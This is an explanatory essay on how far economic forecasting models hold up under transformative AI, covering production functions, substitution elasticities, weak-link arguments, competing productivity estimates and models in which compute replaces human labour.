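# Limits of Economic Forecasting under Transformative AI and Expansion into Space

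## What economic forecasts take for granted

Economic forecasters estimate how output, employment, wages and prices will develop. Governments use these forecasts to plan budgets, and firms use them to plan investment. Forecasters who look more than a few years ahead mostly rely on models, which are sets of equations fitted to past data. Those data come from economies on Earth in which people do the work, own the capital and buy the goods.

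Two developments could take the economy outside that record. One is transformative AI, AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Its most advanced form is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do every task a human can, including physical ones through robots. The other is the spread of production into space, where trade would have to cross far greater distances than it ever has.

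Economists disagree about how useful their models would be under transformative AI. Some expect the models to keep working and to predict moderate change, while others use much the same models and predict radical change. A third group argues that AI able to do all human work would remove the assumptions the models rest on. A fourth argues that a small core of economics, such as scarcity and competition, holds in any world. All four groups use the same few concepts in their arguments.

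### Output, income and productivity

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the market value of the goods and services that an economy produces in a given period. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for price changes. If a country produces only bread, and bakes 100 loaves each year while the price rises from $2 to $3, its GDP rises by half but its real GDP stays the same. "Growth" in a forecast nearly always means growth in real GDP, which is itself a flawed index.

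Spending on output becomes someone's income. The labour share is the fraction paid to people for their work, and the capital share is the fraction paid to the owners of capital. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Trammell describes capital as everything productive besides labour, such as a barber's chair and scissors or the equipment in a factory. In rich countries, the capital share has historically ranged between 20 and 40 percent.

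A production function ties these pieces together. It is a formula that gives output as a function of inputs such as capital and labour. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares economic forecasts for the US Congress, uses one of the oldest, the Cobb-Douglas function. CBO (2021) writes it in terms of growth rates:

growth of output = growth of A + (1 − α) × growth of labour + α × growth of capital

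Here α is the capital share, which CBO takes from historical averages. Suppose α is 0.4, A grows by 0.8 percent a year, hours worked by 0.5 percent and capital by 2 percent. Output then grows by 0.8 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.9 percent a year.

The term A is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour do not explain. CBO (2019) calls it a measure of unexplained growth, which includes every economic development other than the growth of labour and capital, and rejects the reading, often made, that it measures technology. A forecaster needs a future value for A, which the formula does not supply. Mason, in *CBO Forecasts*, reviewed the agency's method step by step and found that almost all the inputs except the potential labour force are extrapolated from trend.

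CBO (2026) accounts for AI in its projection that potential output, the most the economy can sustainably produce, will grow by 2.1 percent a year until 2030 and by 1.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2036. According to the think tank AEI, AI adds 0.1 percentage points to annual productivity growth in that projection. Fortune (2026) reported that this makes output 1 percent higher by 2036 than it would be without AI.

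### One formula, three futures

The Cobb-Douglas function contains an assumption that is easy to miss, because it appears nowhere as a number. It concerns how easily one input can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Below 1, the inputs are gross complements, like hammers and hands. Above 1, they are gross substitutes. A slightly more general formula brings the assumption into the open:

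Y = [0.4K^r + 0.6L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and r sets the elasticity, which is 1/(1 − r). As r approaches zero, the elasticity approaches 1 and the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Suppose competition pays each input what its last unit adds to output. With one unit of capital and one of labour, output is 1 and the capital share is 40 percent, whatever the elasticity. Now suppose capital rises to 100 while labour stays at 1, as if machines had become very abundant but the population had not changed.

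| Elasticity | Output | Capital share | Total wages | Total capital income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | under 1% | 2.7 times | falls by 97% |
| 1 | 6.3 times | 40% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 2 | 21 times | 87% | 4.6 times | 46 times |

All three rows use the same inputs and differ in only one parameter. That parameter determines whether a hundredfold increase in machines improves the economy modestly or transforms it, and whether nearly all income goes to workers or to owners.

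In the low row, where the elasticity is 0.5, output can never exceed 1.67 however much capital accumulates, because labour is a bottleneck, an input whose scarcity limits output even when the others are abundant. This is also why the owners of capital lose in this row. They have a hundred times as many machines, but each machine earns far less than a hundredth of what it did before. In the high row, machines can substitute for the missing workers, so extra machines stay useful. Wages rise in both rows, and they rise more in the high row even though the labour share there falls from 60 percent to 13 percent. A forecast that the labour share will fall is therefore not a forecast that pay will fall.

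The elasticity between capital and labour has little effect on output when capital changes only slightly. If capital rises by 10 percent instead of a hundredfold, output grows by 3.8 percent with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 3.9 percent with an elasticity of 1 or 2. A forecaster who watched only output in a slowly changing economy could use the wrong elasticity for years and hardly notice. Income shares are more informative, and most estimates from past data put the elasticity below 1. CBO's long-run formula sets it at exactly 1. This is a reasonable simplification while income shares stay roughly steady, but it also means that adding machines never changes the capital share in that model.

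Forecasters must also decide where in the formula AI belongs. CBO puts it into A, where it raises output and leaves the shares unchanged. Trammell puts it into the elasticity, arguing that capital and labour have been complements until now but will become substitutes once AI and robots are capable enough. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, lets automation change the weights, the counterparts of 0.4 and 0.6 above, as capital takes over a growing share of tasks. Each choice reflects a different view of what AI is, and much of the disagreement between forecasts comes from this choice, which forecasters make before they look at data.

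### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A conditional forecast describes what follows if a stated scenario comes about, whereas an unconditional forecast describes what will happen. The two are easy to confuse when both are given as growth rates.

The law requires CBO to assume in its forecasts that current legislation will generally stay in force. In early 2009, many private forecasters expected Congress to pass a stimulus package and included it in their forecasts. CBO could not, so its growth projections were lower. Congress enacted the stimulus shortly after CBO published them. In a review of its forecasting record, CBO (2023) cites this difference in assumptions as one reason its errors are hard to compare with those of other forecasters.

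Most economic work on transformative AI is conditional in a stronger sense. For a National Bureau of Economic Research conference in September 2025, the organisers asked economists to assume that such AI exists and work out what it would mean for their own fields. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, in their *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, describe this as an invitation to suspend disbelief. Wossnig likewise reports which taxes do better under given assumptions, and offers no point forecasts. The assumptions matter a good deal. Most of Wossnig's runs fix AI owners' income from their intellectual property at about an eighth of output. In runs where that income rises with automation, it reaches about a quarter of output, and almost half in the extreme case.

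Combining conditional forecasts into an unconditional one requires a probability for each scenario, and the result can mislead. Suppose growth will be 2 percent a year without transformative AI and 20 percent with it, and the chance of getting it is one in ten. The average forecast is 3.8 percent, a rate that occurs in neither scenario. A forecaster who reports the single most likely outcome, as CBO says the Federal Reserve had recently been doing, would report 2 percent. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who sees only the 2 percent could easily conclude that the forecaster thinks radical change is impossible.

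### Three kinds of failure

**Wrong inputs.** A forecaster may put the wrong numbers into a sound formula. AI may arrive sooner or later than assumed, or firms may build fewer machines. In the example above with an elasticity of 2, if capital reaches 10 instead of 100, the economy grows to 3.5 times its original size instead of 21 times. Errors like this are common. US labour productivity (output per hour worked) grew by 2.8 percent a year for the 25 years before 1974, but by only about 1.5 percent a year from then until the mid-1990s. Most forecasters of the 1970s expected the old trend to continue, which CBO cites as part of the reason their growth forecasts for the later 1970s were too high. In principle, forecasters can fix such an error simply by correcting the number and running the model again.

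A structural break is a lasting change in the relations to which economists fitted a model. If AI raised the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour from 0.5 to 2, a forecaster who knew future capital and labour exactly but used the old elasticity would predict that output would grow 1.7-fold, when it would actually grow 21-fold.

The Lucas critique is the classic account of why relationships between economic variables change. *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), by the economist Robert Lucas, discusses the Phillips curve, the observed tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many governments and economists took the curve to mean that they could get more jobs by accepting more inflation. Lucas offered a small model in which the curve appears in the data but this trade-off does not exist. Sellers in the model see the price of their own product at once but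 not the general price level. When their price rises, they cannot tell whether demand for their product has grown or all prices are going up. They guess that it is some of each and produce a little more. Output therefore rises above its trend whenever prices are higher than people expected.

As long as average inflation stays steady, a statistician who compares inflation with output will find a stable relation between them. If a government then permanently raises inflation to exploit this relation, sellers come to expect the higher rate, so it no longer surprises them and output returns to trend. How much output responds to surprise inflation also depends on policy, because sellers infer less from a price rise when the general price level is erratic. The statistician fitted the equation correctly, but it described only how people behaved under the old policy.

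Lucas also observed that working forecasters constantly refit their equations and correct them for recent errors, as though the parameters drifted. This method can predict the next few quarters very well. But he concluded that if the parameters really drift at random, small short-term errors are compatible with unlimited long-term uncertainty. In that case, a good two-year record is no evidence that a thirty-year projection is accurate.

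Lucas was writing about policy, and in a footnote he treated technological change as a separate source of drift, one that a random walk (a series of small, independent steps) probably describes well. AI that could do all human work would cause both kinds of drift at once. It would be a very large technological step, and people would also change their behavior in response, as Lucas argued they do when policy changes. Students who expect software to do accounting will train for something else, and savers who expect high returns on machines will change how much they save.

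Economists answered Lucas's critique by building models that start with individual decisions and market equilibrium. *Economic World Model* (2026) traces how these developed from early equations that recorded how variables move together. Such a model can predict how people will respond to a new tax because it takes their preferences and the available technology as fixed and derives their behaviour from both. It is less useful when the technology itself changes. Lucas thought responses were predictable only where the people affected and the outside observer share a view of what is coming, which is hard to achieve for a technology without precedent. *Position* (2026), which reviews methods for predicting AI's effects on work, adds that applications of such structural models to AI are still relatively scarce.

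**Variables without a definite meaning.** A forecast can also fail because nobody can say whether it came true. The L in a production function stands for hours that people work. If an AI system does a clerk's job, standard practice counts the system as capital and its earnings as capital income. If AI systems one day hold property and sell their own services, statisticians would have to decide whether those earnings are wages or profits, and the labour share could be near zero or near one depending on the decision. Real GDP has a similar problem because it uses prices to compare output in two years, and many of the goods on sale in the later year may not have existed in the earlier one. Better data would not help in either case, because the forecast depends on which definition someone chooses.

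### Temporal validity

Every forecast from data assumes that relations found in the past will hold in the future. Kevin Munger (2019), in *Knowledge Decays*, calls this temporal validity and treats it as a special case of the familiar problem that a study of one town may not apply to another. Researchers can adjust for measured differences between the towns, provided that the first study included some people or places like those in the second. They cannot meet that condition for the future, because it may contain things that no earlier study could have included. In Munger's example, authoritarian governments could once keep the media favourable by censoring them, and research on the subject was correct until enough people carried phones with cameras and internet access. Earlier studies could not have measured the effect of smartphones, which did not yet exist.

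The same gap exists in research on AI and work. *Sci-fi economics*, a 2024 blog post, discusses a well-known study of call-centre workers who received an early language model, in which the less skilled gained most. The post accepts the finding but questions its use as a guide, on the grounds that far better models existed by 2024 and full automation of customer service looked more likely than assistance to workers. For AGI the gap is total, because no country's statistics describe an economy in which machines could do every task, just as none describe trade between planets.

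Jang, Offer-Westort and colleagues (2024) dispute Munger's pessimism in *Gnostic notes on temporal validity*. They argue that all inference needs assumptions, including inference about the present, and that some assumptions are better than others. People trust a light switch to work tomorrow more because they understand the mechanism than because it has worked many times before. They connect Munger's decay of knowledge with Lucas's drifting parameters, and point out that Lucas had an explanation for the drift, which is that people learn and adapt in ways researchers can study. This seems right, and it means that a long run of data is weak support for a forecast about transformative AI. Much stronger support would come from explaining why the relation held and whether that reason will still apply when machines can do the work.

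Published margins of error do not solve the problem. In February 2023 CBO expected growth to average 1.9 percent a year over the next five years, with about a two-in-three chance that the average would fall between 0.6 and 3.1 percent. The agency calculated that range from its own past errors, in forecasts going back to 1976. The range allows for recessions, oil shocks and a pandemic because those years included them.

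## The case that ordinary models will keep working and predict moderate change

Economists who expect moderate change mostly accept that AI will become very capable, but they dispute how much an economy would gain from that. Making one kind of work cheaper helps the economy only in proportion to what people spend on it, and most products also need other work that improves slowly. Standard models already include both limits, so these economists keep using them and argue about the inputs.

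### Adding up the savings

The simplest forecast of this kind multiplies two numbers to get the gain in total factor productivity:

productivity gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving on those tasks

If AI cuts the cost of a tenth of the economy's work by 20 percent, the economy can produce the same output with 2 percent fewer resources. This calculation uses Hulten's theorem, a standard result on how savings in one part of an economy affect the whole, and it is accurate when the changes are small.

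In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used the rule to forecast AI's effect over ten years, and arrived at a total gain of 0.66 percent. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other inputs through the same formula and arrived at 6.8 percent. Both forecasts split each of the two factors in two. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the resulting inputs side by side:

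| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| **Productivity gain over ten years** | **0.66%** | **6.8%** | **about 10** |

Aghion and Bunel chose a higher number in every row, and these three moderate differences multiply to a tenfold gap.

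Some evidence supported each choice. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a study of whether a language model could greatly shorten each task. The 60 percent comes from a study of the abilities each job requires. The 23 percent covers computer vision alone, at the prices of the time, and Aghion and Bunel raised it to 50 percent by assuming that computing costs would keep falling by 22 percent a year. For the saving on labour, Acemoglu averaged two experiments, in which customer service staff became 14 percent more productive and analysts 40 percent. Aghion and Bunel counted the customer service gain at 25 percent, the level it reached after a few months, and added a study of programmers who gained 56 percent. Acemoglu had left that study out because its task was too narrow. When Aghion and Bunel tried the lowest and highest plausible values for every input, the annual gain ranged from 0.07 to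 1.24 percentage points.

Both forecasts are now dated because they rely on experiments with AI from 2023 or earlier, including the call-centre study, whose use as a guide was already being questioned in a 2024 blog post. They also leave out any use of AI to produce new ideas. Economists have since kept the method and changed the inputs. The MIT Stone Center also lists the values behind Anthropic's 2026 scenarios, which give gains of between 0.7 and 13.4 percent over six years. With a range this wide, the formula is mainly a way of converting opinions about AI into opinions about productivity. It is still useful because forecasters must specify which input they disagree about.

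The rule has a more serious weakness when changes are large. It holds each task's share of spending fixed, but people change how much they spend on something when its cost falls sharply.

### Weak links

Suppose a firm produces houses from two tasks, design and construction, which are gross complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Give each task half the weight, and the standard formula becomes:

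1/output = 0.5/design + 0.5/construction

| Design | Construction | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.98 |
| unlimited | 1 | 2 |
| unlimited | 2 | 4 |

Increasing design a hundredfold does not quite double output. Doubling design again then adds only half a percent, while 10 percent more construction adds almost 10 percent, so further growth depends almost entirely on construction. Design has become so cheap that its share of costs has fallen from 50 percent to 1 percent.

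Before the current debate about AI, the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth expand. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, applied this to AI and concluded that growth may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that improve slowly weak links and try to measure how much they matter.

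They begin with an extreme case in which machines become infinitely productive at some set of tasks. If those tasks make up a share s of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by this factor:

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

In the house example, s and σ are both 0.5, and the factor is 2. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so with the same elasticity, unlimited free software would make the economy about 2 percent richer. For cognitive work, meaning every job that someone could do remotely at a computer, Jones and Tonetti take half of what workers earn, or a third of GDP, and prefer an elasticity of 0.3. Infinite productivity in all those jobs would then bring a surprisingly small gain of just under a fifth.

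The result depends heavily on the elasticity. At 0.5 the gain from automating cognitive work is 50 percent, at 0.75 output more than triples, and as the elasticity approaches 1 the gain grows without limit. The calculation also holds everything else constant, so it ignores what displaced workers do next. In the house example, designers who retrained as builders could double construction, and output would reach 4 instead of 2. Many office workers would make poor builders, at least at first, but some would produce something, so the true gain from automating cognitive work would be larger than a fifth.

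History offers some support for the idea that weak links limit growth. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, antibiotics and the internet. The blog Conversable Economist, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), quotes Charles Jones as observing that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Over the same period, capital's share of income rose only from 35 to 42 percent. They also estimate that if firms had automated no more tasks after 1950, at least 87 percent of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Improving machines only at the tasks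 they already did would have added little, because the tasks left to people would have limited output.

These estimates are sensitive to the assumed rate of automation. No statistical agency records which tasks firms automate each year, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool for the data, a step they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, their minimum estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1. The long record of 2 percent growth is also limited as a guide, because people still did part of the work throughout it.

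In Jones and Tonetti's projections, automation speeds up research, which leads to better machines and further automation. If machines keep improving at the pace seen across private business, growth rises only to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been on the old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The equations no longer describe a real economy when income becomes infinite, but the result still shows that weak links alone do not guarantee moderate growth.

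### Why a capabilities explosion might not show up in growth

*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) is the fullest recent statement of the moderate view. Moll and Imas think that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening and will continue, but they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline, though they do not call it a forecast.

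They ask readers to think about how rich a country will be in 15 years before considering growth rates. An economy that doubles in 15 years grows by 4.7 percent a year, more than twice the historical rate. One that grows by 16.6 percent a year becomes ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth stays at 2 percent for the first five years, doubling by the fifteenth year requires 6.1 percent a year over the remaining ten. This exercise is a good way to find out whether people believe the growth rates they quote. It is weaker as evidence about future growth, since a tenfold increase may seem absurd only because nobody has lived through one.

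Moll and Imas accept that the Solow model, a textbook model of growth, can produce explosive growth. In the model, people save part of what they produce and turn it into capital. Each extra machine normally adds less output than the one before, because there are no extra workers to go with it. With a Cobb-Douglas production function and a capital share of 0.4, doubling capital raises output by 32 percent. If automation pushes that share to 0.8, doubling capital raises output by 74 percent, and if machines do everything, output doubles too. People can then invest the extra output in still more machines. Moll and Imas argue that this happens quickly only if five assumptions all hold, and they doubt each one.

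Firms take time to automate, but a model can assume that automation reaches the whole economy and that machines take over each task as soon as they become cheaper than people. Suppose AI makes a firm 50 percent more productive, and firms producing a further 4 percent of output adopt it each year. National productivity growth then rises by only about 2 percentage points.

The weak-links argument depends on whether people keep spending heavily on what machines produce. If automated goods account for 30 percent of spending and their output grows by 30 percent a year, they add 9 percentage points to growth. If falling prices reduce their share of spending to 10 percent, the same progress adds only 3 points. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services that buyers value because a human provides them, which Imas called the relational sector on the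 Dwarkesh Podcast. The shift depends on people's tastes. If people buy so many cheap automated goods that total spending on them rises, growth would be faster by the same arithmetic.

**Someone buys the output, and firms invest to produce it.** Wages pay for much of today's consumption. If income moves from workers to owners who save more of it, sales could disappoint, and firms that expect poor sales have less reason to build factories. More broadly, Diane Coyle points out in *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026) that almost all economic studies of AI examine how it could raise productivity, and few examine what people will want the extra productivity for. Demand seems the weakest limit on the list for growth over decades, since governments can redistribute income and owners can spend it, but it could matter more over 10 years.

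**AI causes no cyber incidents that destroy economic value.** When tasks are complementary, such damage can sharply reduce output. In the house example, cutting design to a tenth lowers output by 82 percent, the same percentage by which a tenfold increase raises it. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links may speed up AI's risks even as they slow its benefits, for instance if someone uses a very capable system to attack the financial system.

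Automating research with AI may not make technology grow explosively, because research has weak links, meaning slow steps that limit the whole process. Aghion and Bunel note that an AI system can propose millions of new materials, but someone must still test them in experiments. Jones makes a similar point about computers, which can invert a matrix almost instantly but rely on people to decide which matrix to invert. His example may not stay true, because choosing what to work on is also a cognitive task that AI might take over.

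The reasons for doubting each assumption do not show that all five must hold. In the textbook model, growth explodes because machines replace workers, and it is not obvious that this also requires AI to automate research. Most of the assumptions are also matters of degree. Automation that is half as fast as a technologist expects may delay rapid growth without preventing it. A baseline of 4 to 5 percent growth would also need a demanding list of assumptions in a country that has averaged 2 percent since 1870.

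Moll has bet money on this view. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he pays the philosopher William MacAskill $40,000 if, by the end of 2033, US real GDP per person rises at least 15 percent above its previous peak within a year. Otherwise MacAskill pays him $10,000. They agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. Andrew Ho, who sided with Moll, made similar bets with two other people on MacAskill's side, also at four to one. At these odds the bet breaks even at a probability of 20 percent, so it would make sense for two people who put the chance at 15 and 25 percent. Moll would still win if growth reached 10 percent a year, even though that would refute his and Imas's baseline.

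### If AI can do the essential tasks too

Human work stops being a bottleneck if machines can do it. Critics therefore object that the moderate view assumes its conclusion by supposing that AI will remain unable to do some essential task. Restrepo studies an economy with AGI and defines bottleneck work as the tasks without which output cannot expand indefinitely. Machines in that economy can do all of these tasks, so human labor no longer limits growth.

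Jones and Tonetti's model has the same property. If people must always do 5 percent of tasks, then with the model's elasticity of 0.3, infinite productivity in the other 95 percent eventually multiplies output by about 3.6. Growth then slows to the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent a year. If machines can do the last 5 percent as well, growth explodes. The long-run forecast therefore depends on a small share of tasks about which past data contain almost no information.

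Other critics think the bottlenecks would ease sooner than the model implies. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that in Jones and Tonetti's model new ideas improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern, whereas real firms would have strong reasons to aim research at whatever was holding them back. The model also has no separate place for digital workers, whose number can grow with investment, or for AI that improves AI. Coey concedes that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build. He also doubts that parameters fitted to the past 40 years will still hold after the last few years of AI progress, which is an instance of the Lucas critique. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) considered nine arguments against explosive growth, including bottlenecks, and judged that none decisively rules it out. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*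 describes a simulation in which growth can pass 20 percent a year when AI has automated only 30 percent of tasks.

Defenders of the moderate view reply mainly with arguments about timing. Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for at least several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. These tasks require capable robots or human trust as well as intelligence. In the published version of his article, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026, in Chinese), Jones accepts that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links, but he thinks this would take decades. Since finishing the article, he has taken leave from Stanford to work for Anthropic.

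A second reply is that adoption is slow, which would hold even if AI could already do every task. Electricity is the usual precedent. Early electrified factories kept the layout of water-powered mills, where one long shaft drove all the machines and similar machines had to stand side by side. The large gains came about thirty years after the invention, when small motors let each machine run on its own and managers could rearrange the factory floor. Evidence on AI fits this pattern so far. In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find that adoption is growing rapidly but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. They judge that AI has had only a small effect on national productivity to date, and they attribute the recent pickup mostly to earlier causes.

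The electricity precedent supports moderate forecasts less than it seems to, because the date it implies for AI's gains depends on when the thirty years begin. Aghion and Bunel start counting in the 1990s, when machine learning became prominent, so they wrote in 2024 that the gains should arrive within a few years. Counting from the chatbots of 2022 would put the gains in the 2050s. Electricity's gains took so long because people had to redesign factories. Electric motors could not help with that work, but AI can do some of the planning, programming and training needed to adopt it. It cannot quickly do much about building permits, long-lived equipment or customers' reluctance to switch. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to doubt double-digit growth in the early 2030s, but a much weaker reason to doubt it in the 2050s.

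Waiting for more data may not settle the matter either. Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model to private business and compare a future in which machines eventually do every task with one in which people always keep 3 percent of tasks. Growth explodes in the first and fades in the second, but the two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

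## The case that ordinary models predict radical change

In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth explodes if machines can eventually do every task. Some economists assume that machines can replace human labour everywhere and work out what follows, otherwise keeping the usual production functions, competitive markets and saving behaviour. Their forecasts depend on that assumption, and they mostly avoid predicting when such machines will arrive.

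### Counting AGI as extra workers

The simplest version of the case uses only the Cobb-Douglas function. In his April 2026 draft *Taking AGI Literally*, the economist Tom Cunningham treats each AGI as one more worker. He starts with 100 million AGIs in the United States, roughly the number of AI chips (in Nvidia H100 equivalents) he expects to exist in 2030, and assumes that the number of AGIs doubles every year.

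Effective labour, meaning people and machines together, then roughly doubles each year as well. With a labour share of two thirds, doubling labour multiplies output by

2^(2/3) ≈ 1.59

so output rises by about 59 percent a year before capital responds. Cunningham puts the increase at a third, which does not follow from his own assumptions and understates his case.

Growth would start below 59 percent because the number of human workers does not double. The United States has about 170 million workers, so when the number of machines rises from 100 to 200 million, effective labour rises by 37 percent and output by 23 percent. By the fourth doubling, machines far outnumber human workers and output grows by 49 percent.

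A richer economy also invests more. Suppose effective labour doubles every year, people save a fifth of output, the capital stock starts at three years' output, and 5 percent of it wears out each year. Annual growth then climbs to about 73 percent in the fifth year and 87 percent in the eighth, and approaches 100 percent. Cunningham adds faster research, using a model by Jones in which productivity growth is proportional to growth in the number of researchers. If the number of researchers grows by 100 percent a year instead of 5 percent, productivity grows 20 times as fast. This step is less secure because the proportion holds only once growth has settled down, which could take much longer than a few years. Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth.

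He also answers the objection that adoption takes decades. Suppose that each year the economy closes only 3.4 percent of the gap between what it produces and what it could produce. At that pace it would take 20 years to close half of a fixed gap. But here potential output doubles every year:

| Year | Potential output | Actual output | Growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | |
| 1 | 2 | 1.03 | 3% |
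| 3 | 8 | 1.37 | 21% |
| 5 | 32 | 2.89 | 55% |

Slow adoption delays explosive growth by only a few years in this calculation, because a small fraction of an enormous gap is still a lot of output. But the result depends on the form of the delay. In year 5, the economy adds more new production than its original output, and builders and electricians might not be able to install that much, however large the gap is. If every new use of AI instead took a fixed 20 years to reach the market, growth would stay normal for 20 years and then explode.

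Cunningham makes a similar argument about regulation. Rules do hold output below its potential, but to keep growth at 2 percent in the table above, they would have to hold output to about 3 percent of potential by year 5. He expects the rewards for evading such rules, or for seceding from the country that imposes them, to become very large. This seems right for rules that restrict the use of AI. A government that limited the number of chips would face less of this pressure, because the gap between potential and actual output would be smaller.

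### Why machines would take over every essential task

Cunningham assumes that machines and people are interchangeable. Pascual Restrepo (2025) derives a similar result from weaker assumptions in *We Won't be Missed*. He assumes that computers can do any task with enough compute, meaning computing power together with the energy and machinery that physical work requires. Some tasks may need vastly more compute than others, and his model treats even a therapist's human touch as a high compute requirement. He also assumes that the total supply of compute grows without limit.

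Restrepo then divides work into two types, bottleneck and supplementary. Output can keep growing only if bottleneck work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable at the margin. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods and keeping order. Supplementary work can stay fixed while everything else grows, without its price rising excessively. Hospitality, crafts and live performance may be supplementary, and he suggests that academic economics may be too.

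The house example from the previous section shows why machines end up doing all the bottleneck work. There, unlimited design could only double output because the amount of construction stayed the same. Suppose computers can also run building machinery, but a unit of construction takes four times as much compute as a unit of design. At first, the computers' owners might use them only for design. As compute grows, another design becomes almost worthless without more construction, and eventually the owners earn more by moving compute into construction, even though it takes more compute per unit. From then on, both tasks can expand together.

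This is consistent with the principle of comparative advantage, under which trading partners specialise in what they do relatively well. As Restrepo points out, the principle does not require both partners to specialise. A very large country that trades with a small one typically produces both goods itself, and computers correspond to the large country in this comparison.

Suppose an economy has 100 people, each of whom can supply one unit of either design or construction. Without computers, they split evenly between the two tasks and produce 50 houses. Once computers can do both tasks, the cheapest way to make a house uses 4.5 units of compute. All 100 people then work in construction, because a builder saves four units of compute and a designer saves only one.

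| Compute | Houses produced | Total wages, in houses | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (before AGI) | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 400 | 178 | 89 | 50% |
| 3,600 | 889 | 89 | 10% |
| 39,600 | 8,889 | 89 | 1% |

The people contribute the same amount as 400 units of compute, so output is (compute + 400)/4.5. People and computers used to need each other to produce output, but now their contributions add up. Output grows almost in proportion to compute. Each person earns 0.89 houses, the value of the compute that their work saves, and this stays the same however rich the economy becomes. In the last row, output would fall by only 1 percent if everyone stopped working, which explains Restrepo's title.

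This ceiling also applies to the pay of people who do supplementary work. If a performer's pay rose above the cost of the compute needed to replace the performance, owners of compute would use it to replace the performer. Restrepo applies this even to work where buyers prefer a human, because he assumes that enough compute can make up for the absence of one. The debate over paid human services is largely about whether buyers would accept such a substitute.

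### What happens to pay

In the table, total wages rise from 50 to 89 when AGI arrives. Restrepo proves that, in his model, total wages can never fall below their level before AGI. Workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce what they used to. If they earned less in the wider economy than they would in the zone, moving them into the zone would raise total output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that already uses everyone efficiently. The guarantee covers workers as a group, so wages in individual occupations can still fall.

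It also requires that labour and compute be the only scarce resources. People in the zone would have to outbid the owners of computers for land and energy. Restrepo thinks the resulting losses would be limited, since AGI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land.

In *The Ambiguous Effect of Full Automation on Wages*, Trammell describes an economy in which investors can put capital either into robots that work alone or into equipment that people use. If the robots improve and the equipment does not, investors move their money to the robots, and people have less equipment to work with. If capital earns half the income in the sector that employs people, each doubling of the robots' productivity then halves wages. Wages rise if the equipment improves as fast as the robots. Trammell concludes that full automation would greatly raise output and greatly reduce labour's share of income,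 but that theory alone cannot determine whether wages would rise or fall.

In other models too, the labour share can fall without wages falling. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers the labour share when the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour exceeds 1, but lowers wages only when it exceeds about 3.

Wages on the way to full automation depend on whether compute or software is scarce. If compute is scarce, Restrepo finds that firms automate tasks gradually, starting with those that need the least compute. Pay in an occupation may fall for a while as machines take over its easier tasks, but total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and only the software is missing, machines take over each task as soon as they can do it. Workers with the last scarce skills may earn very high pay, which drops suddenly when machines can do that work too.

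### How fast compute could replace people

Restrepo's result concerns the distant future, and his figures imply that computing power must still grow a great deal. He cites estimates that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations per second and that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18, so all those computers together would match 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Cunningham counts each H100 as a worker, although the chip performs only about 10^15 operations per second. On the brain estimates that Restrepo cites, Cunningham's 100 million AGIs would equal 100,000 to 10 million workers.

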